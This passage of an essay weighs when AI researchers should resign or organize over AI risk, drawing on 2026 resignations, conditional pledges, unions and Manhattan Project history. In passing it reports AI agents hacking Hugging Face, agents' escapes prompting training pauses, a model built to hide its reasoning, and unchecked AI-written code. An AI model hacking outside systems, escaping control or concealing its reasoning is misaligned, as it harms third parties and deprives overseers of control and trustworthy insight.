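In that essay he also discusses why others stayed. Many wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. The argument about Japan was serious, and a physicist who believed it didn't have to leave when the German threat disappeared. But it was a new reason for anyone who had joined because of Germany. People can honestly change their reasons, as long as they notice the change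 and ask whether the new reason would have persuaded them to join.

By 1942, Germany had given up on building a bomb in time for the war, so Rotblat's reason for working on one was gone before he arrived at Los Alamos. He was unusually conscientious and had doubts from the start, yet he worked on the bomb for most of a year. Like Rotblat, AI researchers rely on secondhand information if they do their work because they believe a rival is reckless or a foreign government is close behind.

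A researcher's reasons for staying can also lapse gradually. Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, led a research infrastructure team, and left in about August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company's leaders were at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later they wanted to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually they thought it was good to push toward AI that improves itself. Each change may have looked reasonable to people who had accepted the one before it, but someone who joined because of the first policy could end up working under the last without ever having decided to.

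Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's defense of its speed depends on distrusting its competitors, which gives the company an incentive to keep thinking badly of them. He noticed how much this had affected his own reasoning only after he left and had hundreds of conversations with people elsewhere, including employees of rival companies. Three months among critics and journalists can bias a person too. But before she resigns, a researcher could ask a few people at rival companies what they fear and what they would do if everyone else slowed down.

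### Four departures in 2026

| | Job | Stated reason | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, February | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | A world in peril, and pressure to set values aside | Planned to study poetry |
| Alex Turner, June | Safety researcher at Google DeepMind | A Pentagon contract without binding limits | Explained his decision in July, testified in October |
| Jacob Coxon, September | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, previously at OpenAI | A race to superintelligence that gambles with everyone's lives | Testified in October, and may return to the industry |
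| David Robinson, October | Led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports | Too little care between launches | Published his case in *The Atlantic* |

Sharma's letter was the least specific. He wrote of "a whole series of interconnected crises" and said "We constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, a hostile online essay by armageddonprose, quotes these words and interprets them as a complaint that Anthropic put competition ahead of safety. Sharma may have meant that, but he doesn't say so in the quoted passages. A vague letter protects confidential information and former colleagues, but it also lets strangers decide what the complaint was.

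Turner had a specific complaint and had spent months pursuing it, partly by working on a staff petition. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight measures, which Google DeepMind's chief executive passed to senior policy staff. Turner says they hadn't finished evaluating it when Google signed. Google says it still opposes both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that lack appropriate human oversight, but Turner told NDTV that those commitments aren't binding. He didn't resign over the risk of extinction, although he puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.

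Coxon announced his resignation shortly after 5 p.m. in San Francisco on Tuesday, September 8. (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, give the date as September 9, which it already was in Europe, while Nolan says Monday.) The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. His complaint was about the race itself, so no manager could have resolved it.

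Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He thought his colleagues were smart and well-meaning, but that the company was "failing to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed", as quoted in Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that he wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants and busy airports, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake doesn't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, improving its live monitoring of models and working more with outside testers.

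Sharma, Turner and Robinson all did work meant to make AI safer, so their departures may have set that work back. Coxon's job was to make models more powerful, and if that was adding to the danger, his departure reduced it slightly. Yet he is the one who has publicly questioned his decision. In a conversation at Stanford that autumn, he said "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving", because he might have had more impact by doing safety research, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. A capabilities researcher who has decided to stop can also consider changing teams instead of leaving, and she should find out whether a transfer is possible before she posts anything.

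### What did resigning achieve?

Coxon's announcement had over 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, two senior researchers still working at Anthropic, supported much of what he said, and a third colleague, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate". Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". Within a week, the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace.

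On October 5, Coxon testified to the New York City Council at a hearing on a package of AI bills. All 51 members were called to the hearing, the first of its kind since 2022. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon expected humanity to lose control of AI on the current path. He also said that AI now writes most of the companies' code and that "people do not check it that carefully anymore." Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, also testified. Kokotajlo warned that companies might think they had solved the safety problem when they had only applied duct tape.

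Of everything that followed Coxon's post, his colleagues' endorsements are the easiest to credit to him, because they were replying to him. Much of the rest might have happened anyway. Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, and OpenAI's chief scientist had warned the day before that the world was unprepared, according to The National. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow development. OpenAI had paused its frontier training in August. Coxon testified to the council voluntarily, but it subpoenaed Turner and Kokotajlo, so it could have held a hearing with former insiders even if he had kept his job.

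Other resignations provide a rough comparison. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Sharma's drew about a million in two days. Leike's post didn't start a national debate, so a resignation and a warning aren't enough to start one. By September 2026, many Americans were already angry about data centers, and 64% told pollsters that building them rapidly wasn't a good thing. Lichtenberg also suggests that Coxon's post set off an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Cascades can spread false warnings as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he is right.

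The comparison can't isolate the effect of timing, because the posts also differed in content. Leike mainly accused one company of neglecting safety, while Coxon said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone, and senior colleagues confirmed what Coxon had said. Still, replaceability also applies to warnings. If the public was ready to listen, another insider might have set off much the same debate a few weeks later. Coxon would then deserve credit for starting it those few weeks sooner, which could matter a great deal if governments used the time well.

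Most people who leave over safety get far less attention than Coxon did, and a post that merely frightens people may not achieve much. The AI reporter who covered Coxon's post for Fortune complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Robinson's essay got less attention but contained a proposal that a regulator could pursue.

### Coxon's critics

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said that asking Coxon about extinction was like "asking your AC guy about climate change", according to Business Today. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reportedly dismissed Coxon's comments as untrue. Coxon was 27, had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and had trained models rather than studied how they might escape control.

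Delangue's joke is fair about forecasting, since three years of pretraining research don't qualify anyone to say when a catastrophe will happen. But an air-conditioning technician does know whether his company checks its repairs. Coxon could likewise report from experience that his colleagues were frightened and no longer read AI-written code carefully. Four months is long enough to learn those things, but a short time to judge how Anthropic behaves when safety is expensive.

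Critics have also asked about his money. He left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested, but he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV reports that when a Stanford professor asked why, he agreed that it was "blood money" and said that he liked money. Keeping the shares weakens his moral position but doesn't make his warning less believable, since a public panic about AI could lower their value. He said he would give the money away if that would change anything, but a donation to safety research probably would, even if only slightly.

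### Who stays behind

If worried people keep resigning, the people who decide what to build next will increasingly be those who see no problem. OpenAI's 2024 departures show how this can happen. Leike and Ilya Sutskever jointly led the safety team that OpenAI dissolved almost as soon as they left (Lawfare). By that August, nearly half of the staff who worked on the long-term dangers of AI had gone, by Kokotajlo's estimate (Fortune, 2024). Leike said he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for "quite some time" (Fortune, 2024), which suggests that he had raised his concerns internally before resigning.

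Two years later, Coxon said that OpenAI's staff hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well. We would expect this difference if worried people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, as Leike did, but it doesn't prove that such moves caused it, because Anthropic's founders had selected for worried people from the beginning. Some worried people had also stayed at OpenAI, as Robinson's departure in October showed.

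Someone who resigns can also help colleagues oppose a company's work from inside, even just by introducing them to each other. Sofia Liguori, who worked on electrical grids at Google DeepMind, considered not returning from maternity leave because of the company's military ties. A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with staff who were organizing a union. She stayed another year to help them before resigning in October 2026, according to *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS).

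Coxon told his Stanford audience that AI companies talk about slowing down only to prevent a mass exodus of employees. If he's right, the risk of resignations gets companies to talk about slowing down, and a researcher who stays should ask what would get them to do it. Turner would reply that the Pentagon contract was the clearest test Google's ethical staff could have faced, and that they won no binding commitment. That one loss doesn't show that staff can never win. But Hirschman's worry about losing a critic hardly applies to a researcher nobody listens to.

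### How much can morality ask?

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argues that you should wade into a shallow pond to save a drowning child even if it ruins your clothes. More generally, he thinks you ought to prevent something very bad if you can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance. By that standard, a salary is a poor reason to do work that adds even a few expected deaths, and one employee's work on AI can add thousands.

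Many philosophers object that such a principle is too demanding. There is always another child to save, so a person who followed it would have little time or money left for her own life. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposes that people may give their own interests extra weight, up to some limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 times, and resigning would be a fifth as bad for a researcher as dying. She may count her loss as equal to 200 deaths. In the earlier example of a company that raises the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, staying adds 1,600 expected deaths if her replacement would do 90% as much, so she must leave. If the replacement would do 99% as much, staying adds only 160, so she may stay.

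Those numbers are invented, and nobody knows what the limit should be, but they show how much a person's circumstances matter. A senior researcher with $20 million in shares she can sell might find resigning only a hundredth as bad as dying. That counts as 10 deaths, so she must leave in both cases. Another researcher may have an H-1B, the usual American visa for skilled workers, which generally gives her up to 60 days to find a new sponsor after her job ends. If she, her husband and their two children would have to return to a dangerous country, and this would be half as bad as death for each of them, their loss counts as 2,000 deaths. She may stay in both cases, at least while she looks for another sponsor.

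But the demandingness objection usually applies to people who decline to help, and a capabilities researcher may be doing harm. Shelly Kagan pointed out in 1984 that Scheffler's permission, taken by itself, would also let people harm others for their own benefit. A factory owner who is poisoning a river can't justify continuing by saying that stopping would be expensive. He might reasonably ask for a few months so that his workers can find other jobs, and a researcher with children and a visa can ask for something similar. The millionaire has much less reason to ask for time. Managers will probably also take her more seriously if she threatens to leave, so she should usually try that before resigning.

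Demandingness is a better defense for safety researchers who want to quit. If a researcher's work makes a catastrophe less likely, Singer's principle might require her to stay in a job that makes her miserable. It seems harsh to say that someone who has spent years reducing the danger may never leave to study poetry. She should still avoid leaving in the middle of work nobody else can finish, and she shouldn't pretend the danger has passed.

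### Exit conditions to write down beforehand

Turner thinks that someone has three honest options when her company's actions seem to conflict with a pledge she made publicly: explain how staying is consistent with the pledge, say that she no longer holds it, or quit. A researcher can hold herself to the same rule in private. She can start by writing down, in one sentence, why she works at the company, and then what would make that sentence false.

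| Why she is there | What would end that reason | What she does first | When she leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My tests can stop a dangerous release." | Managers release two models despite serious failures that she reported | Objects in writing to whoever approves releases | After 30 days without a remedy |
| "I do safety research." | She spends more than half her time for six months making models more powerful | Asks for a transfer | After three months without one |
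| "My company is more careful than its rivals." | It drops a safeguard she relied on while a rival keeps one like it | Asks its leaders for their reasons, and people at the rival for theirs | After 60 days, if the reasons don't persuade two friends outside the company |
| "I can be honest about the danger from here." | A manager tells her to mislead the public or a regulator | Refuses, and reports it | Within a week, unless the company withdraws the instruction |

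She should also write down how she will find out whether her condition for resigning has been met. Rotblat had a clear condition for leaving the Manhattan Project, but for most of a year nobody told him that Germany had already met it by abandoning its bomb program. If her condition depends on what rivals are doing, she needs a source outside her company and a scheduled check every few months. If it depends on facts that only her managers know, she should ask now whether they will tell her.

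A researcher can talk herself out of her conditions for resigning as easily as she can talk herself into a job. She needs to be able to change them, since she may learn something that makes one of them foolish, but she could agree with a friend that any change making it easier to stay won't take effect for a month. If a condition has already been met when she asks to change it, she should leave first and reconsider from outside. Leaving needn't be final, and Coxon has said he might go back.

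A researcher can use the difficulty of leaving as an excuse to stay, so she should make leaving easier early on, for example by saving a year's expenses. She can also draft her resignation letter while she is calm. In it, she should give her specific reason for leaving, say what would have persuaded her to stay, and make one request that her readers could carry out.

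## What can researchers achieve by acting together?

A researcher who drafts a resignation letter usually imagines leaving alone, though dozens of her colleagues may have drafted one too. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, thinks humanity has to slow the AI race to survive, but he says "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". He wrote this in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by more than a thousand employees of AI companies. People can keep racing even if every one of them would rather stop.

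### The assurance problem

Suppose a company has 100 researchers, and each would stop building more powerful models if at least 40 colleagues did too. While nobody has stopped, each of them carries on, but if all 100 stopped, none would want to go back. Both situations are stable, so the group can keep working for years even though everyone would prefer that they all stopped. Philosophers and economists call this an assurance problem, because each person would act if she could be sure that enough others would too.

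In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a researcher would want to keep working even if she knew that all her colleagues had stopped. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies this way, and it may be right, since a company can win customers from a rival that stops. Researchers who would gladly stop if others stopped too have an easier problem, and good information about one another may be enough to solve it.

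Suppose each of 100 researchers will stop work only if at least 40 others do. If 30 stop, each of them sees only 29 others, so they go back to work. If 41 stop, each of them sees 40 others, so they don't go back, and the remaining 59 stop too. A conditional pledge can get the group to that point. Each researcher signs a promise to stop that takes effect only when 41 people have signed. Signing early carries very little risk, because signers keep working if the pledge never takes effect. A lawyer outside the company should hold the names until 41 people have signed, so that managers can't pressure the first few signers.

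In practice, researchers would differ in how many others they would need to stop with them. Suppose 50 of the 100 would stop if at least 40 others did, and the other 50 only if at least 60 others did. A pledge that took effect at 41 signatures would stop the first 50, but the rest would see only 50 people stopping and carry on. It would work better if each signer wrote down her own number and the lawyer found the largest group whose conditions were all met. Here that group is all 100, since each of them would have 99 others.

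In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that a small change in one person's willingness to act can determine whether a whole group acts. He imagined a crowd of 100 in which one person will riot unprompted, the next will riot after seeing one rioter, the next after seeing two, and so on, so all 100 end up rioting. If the second person needs to see two rioters instead of one, only the first person riots. Similarly, a company's staff may be discontented but quiet because one or two of them are slightly more cautious than their counterparts elsewhere.

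Signers may also back out. Alex Turner considered a joint threat to resign while he was at Google DeepMind. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he explains that he thought management could break it by offering the most senior people $15 million each to stay. If a few accepted, the others wouldn't know who was still committed, and would stay too. The organizers could allow for this by requiring 60 signatures, so that if 19 people dropped out, the other 41 would still have enough people resigning with them.

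### What the model leaves out

The researchers in the example care only about what their colleagues do, but a worried researcher also cares whether stopping makes anyone safer, which it may not if rival companies carry on. So she might agree to stop only if 40 colleagues and a similar share of the staff at every other leading company also stop. A pledge can include that condition, but then it won't take effect anywhere if the staff at one company are content to carry on.

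If researchers stop work under a joint pledge, their company can hire replacements, who would probably be less worried than they were. The next model might then arrive a few months late, and the company might have nobody left who would sign another pledge. Developers in other countries may also carry on, and their staff may be unable to sign a pledge safely.

AI systems are doing a growing part of the work, so pledges by researchers cover less of it. Suppose AI does 60% of a company's research and 100 people do the other 40%. If 41 of those people stop, the company loses only about 16% of its research. The loss could be larger if the AI systems need those researchers to direct and check them, but researchers' bargaining power will probably shrink as the systems improve. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind staff gave this expected loss of bargaining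 power as a reason for forming a union now.

### Is there a duty to organize?

In *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970), the philosopher Virginia Held imagines passengers in a subway car watching one man attack another. None of them could safely stop the attacker alone, but together they easily could. Held thinks they are to blame if they do nothing when it's obvious what they should do. If it isn't obvious, they may still be to blame for not getting together to decide.

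Worried AI researchers are more like the second group of passengers, because they disagree about whether to stop work, demand outside evaluators or campaign for a treaty. It is therefore unfair to blame one of them for not starting a strike that most of her colleagues would oppose, but she can be at fault for never finding out what they would support.

Organizing could also do a lot of good. Suppose, as in earlier examples, that a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point. If a year of evening meetings had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing that delay, the meetings would save 8,000 lives in expectation. That is five times as many as a researcher would save by quitting a harmful job in which her replacement would do 90% as much. If the chance were only 1 in 100,000, she would save more by quitting. Nobody can measure these chances well, but she can learn something about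 them by asking ten colleagues whether they would come to a meeting.

Few people have the time or temperament to lead a campaign, and a researcher on a visa may have too much to lose. It is much easier to sign a conditional pledge or answer a colleague's question honestly. Someone who says she would stop if others did should at least tell them, since her silence helps to keep them working. The pledge also gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because one person who badly overestimates the danger can't trigger the pledge alone.

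### Franck and Szilard in 1945

When the atomic bomb was almost finished, scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory tried to influence how it would be used. In June 1945, a committee of seven led by the physicist James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make a nuclear arms race more likely. The committee proposed first demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island. Franck took the report to Washington but couldn't get a meeting with the secretary of war. A few days later, four senior scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, wrote that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war.

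Leo Szilard, another member of the committee, then organized a petition. The final version, dated July 17, had 70 signatures, including his own. The signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the surrender terms in detail and had still refused. The petition moved slowly through official channels and reached the secretary of war's office on August 1. Truman almost certainly hadn't seen it when the United States bombed Hiroshima five days later. At Los Alamos, where scientists were assembling the weapon, Oppenheimer had persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate a petition from Szilard.

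By then the signers had already done most of their work, so they had little left to withhold. Secrecy also kept them from learning how many people at other sites agreed with them. They did better after the war, when they could organize in public. Scientists from the project lobbied against a bill they thought gave the military too much control of atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian commission instead. But this didn't prevent the arms race Franck had feared.

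### Google's staff and the Pentagon, 2018 and 2026

In 2018, roughly 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyze drone footage, and several resigned, according to International Business Times UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The protest led Google to let the contract expire and publish principles that ruled out building weapons. But the Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and the system has reportedly helped to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025.

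In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI published a letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, saying the government was playing the companies off against one another. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote, as quoted in The News International's *Google, OpenAI employees call for military AI restrictions*. This is an assurance problem, and the letter was a sensible response. Clubic's *Des centaines d'ingénieurs chez Google et OpenAI s'unissent pour bloquer l'utilisation militaire* reports that nearly 1,000 current and former employees eventually signed, after proving that they had company email addresses.

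OpenAI made a deal anyway. After employees and customers protested, Sam Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Employees had learned what their colleagues thought, but their employers still didn't know whether any of them would do more than sign their names in protest.

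At Google, Turner instead tried to get Jeff Dean to act, because he thought the company would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers quit but would be hurt by losing ten stars, or perhaps Dean alone. About 250 people at Google DeepMind and Google Research signed his petition asking Dean to do everything he could to stop a deal that crossed basic red lines. Turner found many of them by noting who had reacted with a heart to his messages in an internal channel. Several senior employees also signaled that they would take a stand with Google's chief executive if Dean did, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave.

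More than 600 employees signed a separate letter asking the chief executive to refuse classified work, but Google signed the contract in late April. The campaign may have had some effect before then. Turner had persuaded Dean and several colleagues to sign a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March that the brief had made some Pentagon officials, who also remembered the Maven protest, warier of relying on Google.

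To improve the petition's chances, the signers left out surveillance of people outside the United States. Turner regrets this compromise and now thinks they gave up too much before negotiations began. A narrower request can attract more signatures, but it also limits what management can concede.

Google's staff also had less power than in 2018. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' position and that Google had shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists. Google could also point out that OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms.

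### Would researchers really resign?

A 2019 survey, taken soon after the Maven protest, suggested that researchers were very willing to resist military work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports the answers of 524 machine-learning researchers. Of these, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, while only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own employer took on a kind of military work they objected to, many said they would avoid the project or complain to a superior, and a smaller share said they would resign or threaten to.

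People's actions in 2026 are better evidence than their predictions in 2019. When Turner published his account, he knew of one other person who had left over Google's contract, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security. Sofia Liguori resigned in October over the company's military ties. Others may have left too, and a contract that permits many uses is easier to accept than an order to build an autonomous weapon. Still, there were only three known departures, compared with more than 600 signatures on one letter, so an organizer should probably expect few signers to resign unless they have promised in advance to do it together.

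### "Pacing the Frontier"

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. It warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. Its signers want the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical methods and rules.

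The July 29 copy had 1,171 signatures, and the programmer Simon Willison later counted 1,324. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organize the effort.

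The letter doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is its great strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger is or when to act. Some signed despite serious doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned response to a panicked one. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at Thinking Machines, valued the letter because it helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on, which is what people in an assurance problem lack.

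*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. The letter is therefore better evidence of what companies might agree to than of what staff would do against their employers' wishes. Signing took little courage at a company whose chief executive had also signed, and it didn't commit anyone to stop work if the government ignored the request.

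The companies did not settle into a slower pace that autumn. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models by November 19, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI had paused some training in August and September, but its agents' escapes explain those pauses better than the letter does.

Anthropic's lobbying also looked less supportive than its July statement. In a podcast for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that the company had been quietly showing to people. Under the bill, the government could have halted a training run only if the commerce secretary convinced a court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and each order would have expired after 45 days. Wiblin understands why Anthropic wouldn't want to give a hostile administration broad powers over it, but he thinks the bill would have made reckless companies very hard to stop. After criticism,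 Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that limits state laws. A researcher who signed the letter has good reason to ask her employer which powers to halt training it would accept, and to read the bills it supports.

### Unions and research strikes

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are trying to form the first union at a frontier AI company. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98% in favor of seeking recognition, although employees outside the union hadn't voted (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The union members want Google to restore its pledge on weapons and surveillance, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds.

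Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through a mediation service. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that two unions asked a government committee on November 12 to order a ballot. Google said it had listened to both sides and acted in good faith. On December 1, Steinhorn reported that about 1,200 employees would vote soon.

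Even if DeepMind's UK staff win the right to bargain, they may not get what they want. LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reports that bargaining would cover pay, hours and holidays, but is understood to exclude business strategy. The right to refuse a project seems the most promising demand, because it concerns an employee's own duties. It would be as useful to someone worried about extinction as to someone worried about weapons. But little changes if one researcher refuses to work on a dangerous training run and a willing colleague takes over, so the right becomes powerful only when many people refuse the same project.

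DeepMind staff have also considered research strikes, in which people refuse work that would significantly improve core products such as the Gemini models. This suits worried researchers better than an ordinary strike because only capabilities researchers stop work. Safety and security staff keep checking the models for deception and guarding them from thieves, which nobody would do if everyone walked out.

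Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* argues that American researchers could organize without a formal union. US law protects two or more workers who act together over working conditions, and according to the essay, many safety issues are also workplace issues, including whistleblower protection, staffing, and the automation of researchers' own jobs. On other issues, the essay argues that researchers' scarcity would protect them, since a company would be unlikely to fire a dozen people worth tens of millions of dollars each.

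This is plausible for famous researchers, but the law protects fewer people than readers of the essay might expect. It generally excludes supervisors, who may include the senior people with the most influence. Employers can't fire people for striking over pay or conditions, but they can often hire permanent replacements for them. A junior engineer should therefore find out how easily she could be replaced before relying on the law or the scarcity of her skills.

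Worried researchers could also join a wider labor movement. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that more than 1,600 Meta workers have signed a petition against the company recording their computer use to train AI. Other workers bring numbers and experience, but they have other priorities. If 100 members of a 1,200-person union care most about extinction, its negotiators may well give up a safety demand in exchange for better severance pay. An alliance works best on demands that help both groups, such as the right to refuse a project or protection for people who speak out.

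### Do companies fear losing their staff's goodwill?

Wiblin thinks public criticism of AI companies has achieved a lot for modest effort. He says this is partly because the companies are scared their staff will conclude "that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire good people. The pay figures support this. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026), relaying an Axios report, says packages for the most sought-after researchers have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. It treats OpenAI president Greg Brockman's decision to drop plans for another $25 million as a sign that researchers influence the company's political strategy.

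Google DeepMind offers a smaller example. When Liguori resigned, she published a contract clause that forbade employees from ever disparaging the company, and Steinhorn reports that the company is now looking to amend it. But Google kept its Pentagon contract, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October even though it must have expected their colleagues to be upset. To keep their staff's goodwill, companies seem to make small concessions, such as an apology or a better employment contract, more reliably than large ones. Slowing down would be the largest concession, so staff who want it will probably have to threaten more than disapproval.

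### Competition law, retaliation and reckless rivals

Companies that agree to delay their products risk breaking competition law. Astral Codex Ten suggests that staff could make the deal instead, because agreements between unions get less scrutiny. For example, if OpenAI's managers said they had to build a model that hides its reasoning before Anthropic did, OpenAI's staff could ask Anthropic's staff whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. American law broadly exempts unions from competition law when they act for their own members, but they can lose the exemption by combining with employers to restrict competition. Executives who quietly encouraged such a deal could therefore make it illegal. Organizers need a lawyer before they negotiate with a rival's staff, and a government-backed agreement of the kind *Pacing the Frontier* calls for would be safer.

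A company is less likely to retaliate against a large group than against one person, because firing 41 researchers may badly delay its next model. The people who call the first meetings don't have that protection. Managers can also cite an unrelated reason for dismissing an organizer, and outsiders may never learn whether it was the real one. Organizers should avoid company devices, keep confidential material out of their discussions, and share the visible jobs among several people.

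Joint action may also help less careful developers. Strikes are easiest to organize where the most people are worried, which may be at the most careful company. In the earlier example of a careful company racing rivals twice as dangerous, the overall risk of catastrophe was 17.5%. If a strike took the careful company out of the race and its rivals kept the same pace, the risk would rise to 20%. It would fall to 16% if the rivals took a year longer because they no longer had a competitor to chase, and used the time well.

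A strike at one careful company could make things better or worse, depending on what its rivals do. Its staff can reduce the danger of helping those rivals by pledging to strike only if enough people at other companies sign the same pledge. If too few sign, the staff can still demand changes that wouldn't slow the company much, such as letting outside evaluators publish their findings without its approval.
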